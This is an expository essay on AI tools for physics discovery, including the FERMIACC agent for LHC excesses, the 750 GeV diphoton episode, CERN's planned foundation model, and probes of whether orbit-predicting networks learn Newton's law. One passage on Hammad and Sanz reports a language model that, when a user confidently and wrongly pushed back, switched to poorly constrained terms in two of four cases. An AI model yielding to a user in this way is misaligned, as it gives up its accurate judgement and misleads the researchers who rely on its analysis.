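Precise electroweak measurements leave Albert little to explain today, but the LHC experiments regularly publish small excesses, and theorists invent particles to explain them. The FERMIACC automates that work. Given the PDF of an experimental paper, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI proposes particles that could have caused the excess. Standard physics programs then simulate what the detector would have recorded if those particles existed.

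Agrawal and colleagues chose a general model because general methods that benefit from more computing power tend to overtake methods that depend on human engineering, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". They expect the FERMIACC to improve whenever a better model comes out. But a general model, unlike Albert, may simply recall an explanation from the literature.

### An AI Fermi rather than an AI Einstein

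Agrawal and colleagues use the term "AI Einstein" for a language model that works out the theory of nature through computation alone, which is how many people imagine progress in physics happening. They think this could succeed where existing data, thought experiments and consistency conditions leave only one answer. Albert's top quark is roughly such a case. But they expect most problems in particle physics to be different, because infinitely many theories agree with everything measured so far. They think physicists already have too many viable theories and need better ways to tell them apart.

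They propose an "AI Fermi" instead, after Enrico Fermi, who was both a theorist and an experimentalist. It would explore the viable theories, test them against data from many experiments and discard the ones that fail. (The name also honours the FERMIAC, an early analogue computer for simulating random processes.)

An AI Fermi could work entirely with ideas that humans understand. The FERMIACC's published proposals are ordinary quantum field theories that a graduate student in the field could read, and its main advantage is speed. According to OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026), it can produce a hypothesis in seconds and complete a full pass through simulation and analysis in less than ten minutes, compared with weeks for a student.

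### Proposer, critic and patcher

For each experimental paper, the FERMIACC starts several independent runs at different sampling temperatures, so that some stay close to the most likely ideas and others explore less likely ones. In each run, a proposer fills in a fixed form with the pattern in the data, two to four pieces of evidence from the paper, the new fields with their charges and masses, their interactions, a value for every coupling, and the decays that would produce the excess. Because the format is fixed, later programs can use the proposal directly.

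A critic then grades the proposal on six criteria:

- whether it rests on the experimental paper
- whether it is new
- whether the physics is consistent
- whether it is specific
- whether the simulation programs can run it
- whether each mass and coupling has an order-of-magnitude justification

Each grade is PASS, REFINE or FAIL, and the worst of the six determines the overall result. If the result is REFINE, a patching agent makes the smallest changes that satisfy the critic, and the critic grades the proposal again. The loop stops when the proposal passes, fails beyond repair or reaches the limit on patches.

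One of the proposals for the 750 GeV excess shows what the justifications look like. It has a neutral particle A with a mass of 750 GeV and a heavy quark T with a mass of 1,200 GeV. Gluons make an A through a loop of T quarks. The proposer wanted an effective coupling between A and gluons of c = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV, and used the estimate

c ≈ α_s·y / (8π·m_T)

where α_s ≈ 0.09 is the strength of the strong force and y is the coupling between A and T. Solving for y gives 10. The model's notes describe this as strong but acceptable, because it is below 4π (about 12.6).

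The critic passed the proposal even though its conclusion is doubtful. The arithmetic is right, but each additional loop adds a factor of roughly y²/16π², which is 0.63 here, so the corrections left out of the estimate could be nearly as large as the estimate itself. The coupling y is also much larger than the top quark's coupling to the Higgs, which is about 1 and is the largest of its kind in the Standard Model.

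To avoid repeating proposals, the FERMIACC keeps a database of its earlier ones. It labels every new field by its spin, colour, weak charge and hypercharge, whether it is its own antiparticle, and how it behaves under mirror reflection combined with swapping matter and antimatter. A search for the same set of labels finds similar proposals. The language model then compares how the particles in each theory are produced, decay and interact. Two theories with the same fields can therefore count as different, but not if they differ only in the names of their particles.

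A proposal can pass this check because of a part that is later left out of the simulation, as the proposal with A and T did. According to the critic's summary, the collider signal matched an existing entry, but the theory counted as new because of the heavy quark. But the heavy quark was left out of the simulation, so the FERMIACC simulated a theory that was already in its database.

### From the form to simulated collisions

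Once a proposal passes, the language model writes it as an extension to the Standard Model file that FeynRules reads. If FeynRules or an earlier check rejects the file, the error messages go back to the language model, which rewrites the file but is not allowed to change the theory. Further checks confirm that the necessary couplings are still present after the export and that MadGraph can generate at least one diagram for the process. The rest of the simulation chain then runs as it would for a human theorist.

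Other agents read the experimenters' selection cuts and write the code that applies them. They look for the measured counts in public databases and, if they can't find them there, read points off a plot. The FERMIACC doesn't yet test this code on a signal for which the experiment has published the fraction of events that pass the cuts, so a misread cut could change the predicted number of events without anyone noticing. Agrawal and colleagues plan to add such a test.

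FERMIACC can't simulate theories with new force carriers, with additional fields that, like the Higgs field, have a nonzero value in empty space, or with new particles whose masses come from mixing. These restrictions are serious, because the theory of the weak force had all of these features when physicists proposed it in the 1960s. When a proposal includes any of them, FERMIACC simulates a reduced version without them, and no program checks that the reduced version follows from the full theory.

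### What the FERMIACC proposed

Agrawal and colleagues report six proposals to explain excesses in four experimental papers. A jet is the spray of particles that a quark or gluon leaves in a detector. An octet is a particle that carries colour as a gluon does, and 1 TeV is 1,000 GeV.

| Excess | Local significance | Proposal | Result of simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMS, two photons near 760 GeV | 2.6 sigma | Neutral particle A, with heavy quarks behind its couplings | Reasonable rate |
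| ATLAS, two photons near 750 GeV | 3.6 sigma | "Hypercharge axion", which couples only to the hypercharge field | Described as viable |
| The same ATLAS excess | 3.6 sigma | Neutral particle S that couples to gluons and the hypercharge field | Too few events |
| CMS, four jets at 3.6 TeV, in pairs of 1 TeV | 3.9 sigma | Neutral particle that decays to two octets | Too few events |
| CMS, four jets at 8.6 TeV, in pairs of 2.15 TeV | 3.9 sigma | Similar, with a different type of octet | Too few events |
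| ATLAS, two jets at 1.3 TeV plus an electron | 2.8 sigma | Octet made together with a W boson, which supplies the electron | No shortfall reported |

The third proposal is almost the same as the small theory of S written out in the first section. It failed because the proposer chose a weak coupling to gluons. Its reasoning was that S particles that decay back into gluons don't produce photons, so a weak gluon coupling would protect the photon signal. In fact it does the opposite. The gluon coupling also controls how many S particles the collider makes, so the number of photon pairs is proportional to

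Γ_g·Γ_γ / (Γ_g + Γ_γ)

where Γ_g and Γ_γ are the rates at which S decays to gluons and to photons. If Γ_g is a hundredth of Γ_γ, 99% of the S particles decay to photons but the collider makes hardly any. If Γ_g is a hundred times Γ_γ, only 1% decay to photons, yet the signal is a hundred times larger than before. The real cost of a strong gluon coupling is that S would also appear as pairs of jets, which other searches limit, but the FERMIACC didn't consult those searches.

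The proposer made the same mistake in both four-jet theories. The critic had approved all three theories, including their parameter estimates, and only the simulation exposed the problem. This is good evidence for checking theories with physics programs rather than a second language model. Agrawal and colleagues designed the FERMIACC so that simulation results can go back to the proposer, but they didn't use that feature here, so each theory got only one attempt. A second attempt might well have fixed the coupling.

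The two-photon cases are a weak test of invention because, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, the language model's training data already covered the possible explanations. Even the unusual hypercharge axion had appeared in an earlier paper. The four-jet excesses are a better test because physicists had published only three explanations besides the one in the CMS paper. One of the three also uses octets, but Agrawal and colleagues judge the FERMIACC's theories to be distinct from all of them.

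They also chose a strong coupling between the heavy particle and the octets to broaden the heavy particle's mass peak. The data don't require a broad peak. *Search for resonant production of pairs of dijet resonances through broad mediators* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) puts the 8.6 TeV excess at 3.9 sigma for a narrow particle and 3.6 sigma for the broadest it considered. The case for a particle there depends mostly on two events, plus a third at a lower mass that could belong to a broad peak. After allowing for the other masses where an excess might have appeared, the significance drops to 1.6 sigma, which means background alone would produce an excess at least this large about 1 time in 18. For the 3.6 TeV excess, the significance drops to 2.2 sigma.

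Because the octet proposed for the ATLAS excess with an electron carries colour, the LHC should also produce it in pairs, and each pair would leave four jets. Searches for four jets might already exclude it, but FERMIACC compared the octet only with the paper it had read.

### The rise and fall of the 750 GeV excess

ATLAS and CMS presented their 750 GeV excesses on 15 December 2015. Neither excess was close to 5 sigma, but they appeared at about the same mass in two independent detectors, and two photons are an unusually clean signal. The ATLAS peak also seemed to be about 45 GeV wide, which suggested a particle that decays very quickly.

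Theorists started writing papers at once, a practice physicists call "ambulance chasing". Within months, Backović (2016) had a mathematical model of it in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*. He assumed that both interest and the supply of unexplored ideas decline after an announcement, with the number of new papers per day falling roughly as one over the time elapsed. The model fitted nine episodes, including the 2011 report of faster-than-light neutrinos, which turned out to be an experimental error. From the first 50 days of papers on the 750 GeV excess, Backović predicted a total of 304 ± 34 by September 2016. The actual total was more than 500, so theorists were not running out of explanations as fast as he had assumed. The burst shows up as a small peak in the field's yearly output, according to *Particle physics facing a pandemic* (2021).

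For a while the evidence seemed to get stronger. In papers published in June 2016, ATLAS reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma, and CMS reported 3.4 sigma in an analysis that now included its 2012 data. CMS still described a "modest excess" in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). The probability that chance would produce such an excess somewhere among all the masses searched was about 2% for ATLAS and 5% for CMS.

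Meanwhile the LHC was collecting more data. The number of events from a real particle grows in proportion to the amount of data, while random fluctuations grow only as the square root, so four times the data should roughly double the significance of a real signal. In *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, the CMS Collaboration (2016) analysed about four times as much data as it had collected in 2015. It fixed its event selection before looking at the relevant masses, and found no excess near 750 GeV. The largest bump was now at 620 GeV, with a global significance below one sigma. ATLAS found no excess at 750 GeV either. The two collaborations announced their results in August 2016, and interest in the particle collapsed.

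*What Makes A Discovery* (2023) attributes the episode to the large number of searches at the LHC. It puts the chance of such a striking excess in any one search at about 5 in a million. If physicists have carried out the equivalent of 10,000 searches, the chance that at least one would produce such an excess is about 5%. The figure of 10,000 is illustrative, since nobody knows how many independent searches there have been.

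### What an explanation of an excess is worth

The FERMIACC found several theories for the 750 GeV excess that Agrawal and colleagues consider viable, and together they cover most of what theorists proposed at the time. There was no particle. A system that can explain a fluctuation as easily as a real signal gives no information about which of them it has been shown, as Bayes's rule makes clear:

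odds after = odds before × P(explanation found, if real) / P(explanation found, if a fluctuation)

Suppose a physicist thinks the odds are 1 to 99 that a new excess is a real particle. If the FERMIACC finds a theory for every excess, whether it is a real particle or a fluctuation, then finding one leaves the odds at 1 to 99. If it could explain every real particle but only a tenth of fluctuations, finding a theory would raise the odds to 10 to 99. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how often it finds theories for fluctuations. They could measure this easily by moving the bump in a real paper to a random mass, or inventing a bump, and counting how often the FERMIACC finds a theory for it.

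The problem gets worse with scale, and Agrawal and colleagues want to explore "innumerable hypotheses across innumerable experiments". Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, simulated sets of 28 histograms without new particles and scanned each histogram for bumps. A local excess of 5 sigma somewhere in a set had a global significance of 2.5 to 2.8 sigma. With 280 histograms, this fell to about 1.5 sigma, so roughly one set in 15 would contain such a bump by chance. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because Chekanov and Weik treat the histograms as independent, whereas real ones overlap. But the LHC experiments could make more than 50,000 histograms of this kind. Their example is the same ATLAS excess with an electron, which the FERMIACC explained. Its significance falls from 2.8 to 0.5 sigma after allowing for other masses in the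 same histogram, so chance alone would produce an excess at least as large about three times in ten.

OpenAI describes the 750 GeV excess as a false alarm that took up years of human effort, and says the FERMIACC is designed to resolve such cases quickly. The FERMIACC could have saved effort, since at ten minutes each, 500 explanations would take it about three and a half days. But theorists had produced 500 explanations by hand without resolving the case, and producing them faster would not have changed that, because showing that the particle didn't exist required new collisions.

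A theory is more useful when it predicts something beyond the excess it explains. All three of the FERMIACC's two-photon proposals couple the new particle to the hypercharge field, which is a mixture of the photon and the Z boson. Each therefore predicts that the particle also decays to a Z and a photon, at about 60% of the two-photon rate. Experimenters could look for these decays. The hypercharge axion is also produced with two extra jets close to the beam direction. The ATLAS search neither required nor rejected such jets, so its events could have helped to distinguish the axion from S.

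The published version of the FERMIACC doesn't follow up predictions like these. It can propose theories and check each one against the histogram that prompted it, but an AI Fermi would also have to distinguish between them. Agrawal and colleagues intend to add tests against related searches, which would probably improve the system more than making its proposals more inventive.

### Later systems

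Several groups released related tools later in 2026, most of which gave the language model less to do. According to *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (2026), all the agents available for fundamental physics rely on established programs for analysis and simulation.

Saad (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building*, goes furthest in this direction. The user chooses the new particles, and ordinary code writes every term that the symmetries permit and checks for gauge anomalies. The code does essentially the same task as the Uppsala transformer, but with exact rules instead of a trained network. The language model only interprets the user's requests and starts the right calculations, so the program proposes no theories of its own. Unlike the FERMIACC, it handles additional fields with nonzero values in empty space and works out how particles mix.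 Neither program supports new force carriers. For dark matter, *ADROIT* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, with language-model agents that help experienced physicists prepare inputs and interpret results while established codes do the calculations.

In *Language-Guided Hypotheses Generation for Sparse SMEFT Analyses*, Hammad and Sanz (2026) let a language model propose hypotheses. They class DarkAgents, a system by Lucente, Pascoli, Sala and Zandi, with tools that mainly automate analyses. Hammad and Sanz's model picks small sets of extra terms of the kind that Kumar and colleagues searched. With 52 terms to choose from and at most three in a set, there are 23,478 possible sets, too many to fit each one fully. The model uses the results of earlier fits to suggest a few sets to try.

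In 50 runs with differently worded requests, the same set of terms came up 45 times. The software also found the right stored fit in 45 runs, so the agreement may reflect successful retrieval rather than a stable physical judgement. In a sample session that Hammad and Sanz print, the winning set is the first entry in a list that the model received. The list ranks combinations of terms by how precisely the data measure them, not by how well they explain a deviation, and the software runs no new fit to test how well they do.

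Hammad and Sanz also tested how the model responds to a user who is confidently wrong. They told it that the terms it had proposed were irrelevant and that the tightly constrained ones were misleading. In two of four cases, it switched to terms about which the data contain roughly 98% less information. Any set of terms the user accepts goes into the database for later sessions, so a mistake like this could influence future proposals.

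Three of the four physicists behind Albert have turned to cosmology. In *CosmoAgent*, Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to write Lagrangians for dark energy and modified gravity, then tested the resulting theories against data on supernovae and the large-scale distribution of galaxies. They ranked the theories by the Akaike information criterion, which here amounts to chi-squared plus 2 for each adjustable parameter. All eight models found theories that scored better than the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy never changes. Seven arrived at the same well-known alternative, a slowly changing field called quintessence.

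The best improvement was 3.3 points, which favours the new theory by about 5 to 1 under the usual conversion, exp(3.3/2). That would be weak evidence even if nobody had tried any other theory. The criterion penalizes a theory for its own parameters but not for the number of other theories the language models tried first.

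## Models that predict without stating a theory

Albert, the FERMIACC and the cosmology agents all write their theories down. A network trained to predict measurements directly has only an implicit theory, which people can use only by giving the network more inputs.

A network that predicts well may contain no law that anyone could write down. Training rewards correct predictions, and different calculations can produce the same predictions. Planetary orbits are the standard example. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse, so a program can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve. A program can also use Isaac Newton's law to calculate the force between the planet and the sun, and from that the planet's motion step by step. The two methods agree for one planet orbiting one star, but only Newton's law helps predict the path of a spacecraft that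 fires its engine.

Fleming and colleagues hope that physicists can extract theories from large networks, and it matters a great deal whether those theories resemble Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force.

### CERN's Large Physics Model

On 15 October 2026 CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral to develop a "Large Physics Model". CERN describes it as the first foundation model for collider physics, meaning a large network that engineers train once and then adapt to many tasks. A chain of specialised algorithms now turns detector signals into a list of particles. The new model would do this whole job, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. It would learn from billions of simulated proton collisions.

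*CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) describes FLARE, a planned model that should match the complexity of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The first phase covers only jets, and the second would extend the model to entire collisions. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's AI work, thinks a model of entire collisions could become the starting point of every analysis, but he calls the project "high-risk, high-gain" and says it may not work. Sascha Caron, a physicist on ATLAS who is not directly involved, believes CERN could build one of the biggest scientific AI models.

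CERN and Mistral gave no timeline or budget, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). EconoTimes' *CERN and Mistral AI Agree to Develop a Model for Collider Research* (2026) adds that they set no milestones or performance benchmarks. The closest thing to a deadline is the upgraded LHC, which should start around 2030 and produce ten times as many collisions.

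Simulated collisions are a sensible choice for learning to identify particles because the simulator records which particles were really there. But a simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in. If someone extracted FLARE's implicit theory perfectly, they would get the Standard Model, or whatever other theories the simulations included, along with a description of the detector. FLARE could still contribute to a discovery by flagging real collisions that look unusual, but physicists would have to find a theory to explain them some other way.

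### Clustering the particles of the 1960s

Three physicists at NYU Abu Dhabi used real measurements and much simpler methods. In *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI*, Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo (2025) apply standard clustering methods to tables of particle properties. NYU Abu Dhabi announced the study in March 2026 in *New Study Shows AI Recreates Foundations of Particle Physics*, and said that AI had independently rediscovered principles that took physicists decades to find.

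One of the quantities it recovers is baryon number, which separates baryons, such as the proton and neutron, from mesons, such as the pion. The physicists made a table with a row for each particle and a column for each possible decay product, and entered 1 if the product appears and 0 if it doesn't. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns along which the rows differ most. Baryons and mesons separated, and the separation was clearer when the table included the products of later decays, because a baryon's chain of decays always ends in a proton or neutron, each of which has its own column.

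The more striking claim concerns the Eightfold Way, a scheme that groups baryons and mesons by the regular patterns they form when sorted by electric charge and strangeness, a quantum number that the strong force conserves. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently noticed these patterns in 1961. Abdelhaq and colleagues gave their program the mass, spin and lifetime of 36 baryons and mesons, plus the leptons (the electron and its relatives). One algorithm arranged the particles on a map with similar ones close together, and another divided the map into five clusters. The clusters largely matched the families of the Eightfold Way.

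However, anyone could get the same families by sorting the table by spin, because its four families have different spins (0, ½, 1 and 3/2). The physicists anticipated this objection and included the leptons as a test, since leptons have spin ½ like the proton's family. The electron and neutrinos did form their own cluster, but they are also far lighter than any baryon. So the test shows that mass affects the clusters too, but not that the model found a symmetry.

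Several other choices went into the inputs:

- The measurements are modern values from the Particle Data Group's database, not those of the 1960s.
- The physicists chose which particles to include, and set the number of clusters at five.
- The proton has never been seen to decay, so they gave it an arbitrary lifetime of 10⁵⁰ seconds.
- The table includes the Ω⁻ (omega-minus), which nobody had seen when Gell-Mann and Ne'eman proposed their scheme.

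The last of these is the most important. Physicists predicted the Ω⁻ from a gap in the pattern and found it in 1964, which confirmed the classification, as *A new game with Quark Matter Cards* (2024) recounts. Clustering can't make such a prediction, because it only groups the particles it is given. Abdelhaq and colleagues describe their work more cautiously than their university did in its announcement. They call their approach "essentially only kinematical" and say that they matched the clusters to the known families themselves. They have not yet recovered quarks or any of the forces.

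### Symbolic regression on three masses

Symbolic regression goes a step further than clustering and searches for a formula. The family of the Ω⁻ makes a good small example. Let n be the number of units of strangeness, ignoring the sign. The particles with n = 0, 1 and 2 have average masses of 1,232, 1,384.6 and 1,533.4 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV). The search runs as follows:

1. A person supplies the variable n and some building blocks, such as constants, addition, multiplication and exponentials.
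2. The program writes many short formulas at random and adjusts the constants in each to fit the data.
3. It scores each formula by its error, with a penalty for length.
4. It keeps the best formulas, changes them slightly (for instance by replacing a constant with an expression), and goes back to step 2.

Here are four formulas that it might try, with the mass that each predicts for the Ω⁻, which has n = 3:

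| Formula | Typical error on the three masses (MeV) | Prediction for the Ω⁻ (MeV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m = a | 123 | 1,383 |
| m = a·exp(bn) | 4.7 | 1,713 |
| m = a + bn | 0.9 | 1,685 |
| m = a + bn + cn² | 0 | 1,679 |

With any reasonable penalty, the program would choose the straight line, because a third constant reduces the error by less than 1 MeV. The measured mass of the Ω⁻ is 1,672 MeV, so the line's prediction is within 1%. The last formula happens to come closer, but it has as many constants as masses, so its perfect fit was no reason to trust it.

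The straight line is a special case of the Gell-Mann–Okubo mass formula, which also covers the proton's family. *Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning* (2022) uses only the masses of the particles in these two families to search for the full formula.

The same method can turn an implicit theory into a stated one. A researcher gives a trained network many inputs, records its predictions, and searches for a formula that reproduces them. If the network has learned a compact law, the search should find it.

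### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this on a network that predicts planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position.

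It predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by looking at how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends entirely on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the state as the right answer, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each one (that is, trained it a little further). If the network represented orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for similar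 states and similar answers for very different ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it did badly on the rest. For a larger test they used about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. The search had all the building blocks it needed to write this, but it returned a different formula for each of five samples, including:

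- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂)

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a very simple predictor that had access to the true state. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the fault was not in the search.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when none fits well. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the first formula above is nearly constant. The formulas are better evidence that the network's force predictions follow no compact law than that the network uses five strange laws.

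Their results on the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always choose a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move requires only part of the information on the board, so training did little to make the network learn the rest.

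They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models of 2025. Each model received a planet's trajectory with the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to fill in the others without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Two replies, and a test without a known law

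Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the bins caused the failure. A network starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn the layout of space. They examined the network that Vafa's group had released and found that it had learned this layout only roughly. That makes it hard to calculate a planet's distance from the star, and therefore the force.

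They trained new networks on continuous coordinates instead, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. They then used linear probes to test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matches a particular quantity. An R² of 1 means a perfect match.

| Past positions the network could use | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
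| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long memory the network learned Kepler's ellipses, and with a short one it learned Newton's force. The reason is visible in the approximate equation for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt²

A network given only two positions must calculate the last term to predict well, whereas one given 100 can fit an ellipse. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's law has this form, so their design supplied much of the answer. All their orbits also had the same central mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on that mass.

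The networks with longer memories also made more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A physicist who picked the network with the smallest error would therefore have picked the one further from Newton's law.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original network did contain information about the force, and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment with the network frozen. In solar systems outside the training range, a linear probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a formula with a 1/r² term, plus a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass. This is closer to Newton's law but doesn't match it, and the probe's average error was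 still about 25%.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of simulated supernova explosions. The frozen probe correctly showed almost no correlation, but full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71 because the extra training taught the network the answer.

This reply and the original result are compatible, because the network can hold information about the force without using it to learn something new. Both replies started from the right answer, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to discover an unknown law. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, researchers using a probe must know in advance what to look for.

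Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a test that partly avoids this. They study networks that control simulated machines by predicting how their own internal description of the machine will change. The description a network predicts should match the one it forms after observing what the machine really does, and researchers can compare the two without knowing the machine's laws. But a network that describes every situation identically would pass, so researchers must also check that the description preserves the machine's full state, which requires knowing that state.

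Researchers tested three types of network on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a simple robot arm. Networks that worked from images often completed the task even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Across 30 control tasks, one network's success was essentially unrelated to the quality of these predictions. If success at a task is a poor guide to whether a network has learned the dynamics of a pendulum, it is probably also a poor guide for particle collisions.

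### Finding the right variables

The search for the mass of the Ω⁻ worked because someone supplied strangeness, a quantity physicists had to invent. Most methods for discovering equations depend on this kind of prior knowledge, according to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023).

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) describes a program that uses videos of systems such as elastic double pendulums and flames to estimate how many variables are needed to describe each system, and then proposes a set of them. The variables were good for prediction but hard to interpret.

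A simple pendulum shows why this is to be expected. In suitable units, its angle θ obeys θ″ = −θ for small swings, where each prime means a rate of change. Suppose a network happens to use u = θ³ instead. This contains exactly the same information, but the law becomes

u″ = (2/3)·(u′)²/u − 3u

Both equations give the same motion, so training a network for accuracy doesn't determine which variable it uses. A physicist who saw only the second equation might never recognise that it describes a pendulum. A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), looks for variables that change smoothly over time. This excludes some bad choices, though infinitely many smooth ones remain.

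*What Should a Large Language Model See?* (Yang and Thomson, 2026) leaves the choice to people. The goal is to find the equation behind a changing field, such as a chemical concentration spreading through a liquid. A program measures a few quantities that a theorist would want, such as how fast ripples of different wavelengths fade, and a language model proposes an equation from a summary of about 300 tokens.

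They scored each equation from 0 to 1 by how well its terms matched the true ones:

| What the language model received | Average score | Exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements of the field | 0.720 | 14 of 44 |
| Measurements of a different field | 0.244 | 4 of 44 |
| Raw slices of the field | 0.225 | 2 of 43 |
| Nothing (the best single equation for all fields) | 0.391 | 7 of 44 |

The low score for mismatched measurements shows that the language model used the measurements it was given. The comparison with raw data is less conclusive, because 15 of the model's answers to the raw data could not be scored. All the fields came from noise-free simulations built from only eight possible terms. Yang and Thomson say that their measurements would need better protection against noise before anyone used them on a real experiment.

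Much of the result also comes from the measurements. Suppose a field u obeys ∂u/∂t = ν∇²u + σu, where the first term spreads it out and the second makes it grow. A ripple with wavenumber k (a larger k means a shorter wavelength) fades at the rate νk² − σ. If ripples with k = 1 and k = 2 fade at rates of 0.3 and 1.5, then 3ν = 1.2, so ν = 0.4 and σ = 0.1. The program does this calculation before the language model receives any input, and the score was perfect on the six simplest equations of this kind. When the equation had a nonlinear term, the measurements showed only that such a term existed. The language model had to guess its form, and the average scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.63.

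## Why fitting the data does not single out one theory

When Yang and Thomson's measurements showed only that an equation contained some nonlinear term, the language model had to guess which one. This is a small case of underdetermination, the situation in which several different theories fit the same data equally well. The search for the mass of the Ω⁻ contains another. The straight line m = a + bn fits the three known masses to within about 1 MeV, but so does

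m = a + bn + c·n(n − 1)(n − 2)

for any value of c, because the extra term is zero when n is 0, 1 or 2. For the Ω⁻, with n = 3, it adds 6c. If c is 10 MeV, the prediction rises from 1,685 to 1,745 MeV, and other values of c would give any mass at all. A cleverer search of the same three masses wouldn't help.

### The philosophical argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two problems, both found in the early twentieth-century work of the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The first concerns failed predictions. A theory predicts a measurement only with the help of other assumptions, such as how the detector works, so a wrong prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers blamed an unknown planet and found Neptune. They also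 proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and Newton's theory was wrong. Physicists face the same choice today with CDF's high value for the W mass, and Fischer and colleagues chose to doubt the measurement.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough others. Larry Laudan replied that being able to keep a belief this way doesn't show that it would be reasonable to do so.

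Duhem's other problem is about theories that succeed, and it matters more for a machine search:

1. Physicists' reason for believing a theory about things they can't observe directly is that it fits the evidence.
2. Every such theory has at least one serious rival that fits the evidence equally well.
3. If two theories fit equally well, the evidence gives no reason to believe one over the other.
4. So the evidence doesn't justify believing the theory.

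The second premise is the hardest to establish. Anyone can invent a silly rival to a theory, such as the claim that it holds only while somebody is looking, but the same can be done for any belief, so such rivals pose no special problem for physics. Bas van Fraassen gave a better example. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. But a physicist can drop the claim about drifting without losing anything.

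Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, argued from history instead. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported the theory that later replaced it, which nobody had yet thought of, and the same was true of Descartes's mechanics and then Newton's. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of. These rivals need to match only the evidence collected so far. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill had similarly suggested that there are probably a thousand more possible hypotheses which "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

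Philip Kitcher responded by asking for an actual rival before losing any confidence. This is a fair demand, because supposed rivals often turn out not to fit the data. *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022) argues that nobody has shown that the best-known alternatives to quantum mechanics reproduce the predictions of quantum field theory. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, defends a different objection, that science as a whole may still think of alternatives that individual scientists miss.

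### Simplicity, unification and new data

Most physicists would reject the third premise. They would choose the straight line over the formula with the extra term because it is simpler. According to *The Once and Present Standard Model of Elementary Particle Physics* (Wells, 2019), the Standard Model owes its position to its agreement with experiment and to virtues like simplicity and ease of calculation. Wells adds that physicists can accept it as the standard theory without believing that it is correct. It is also unclear whose idea of simplicity should count. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) suggests that the theories physicists know may be the ones that followed most naturally from earlier theories, rather than the simplest explanations of the data.

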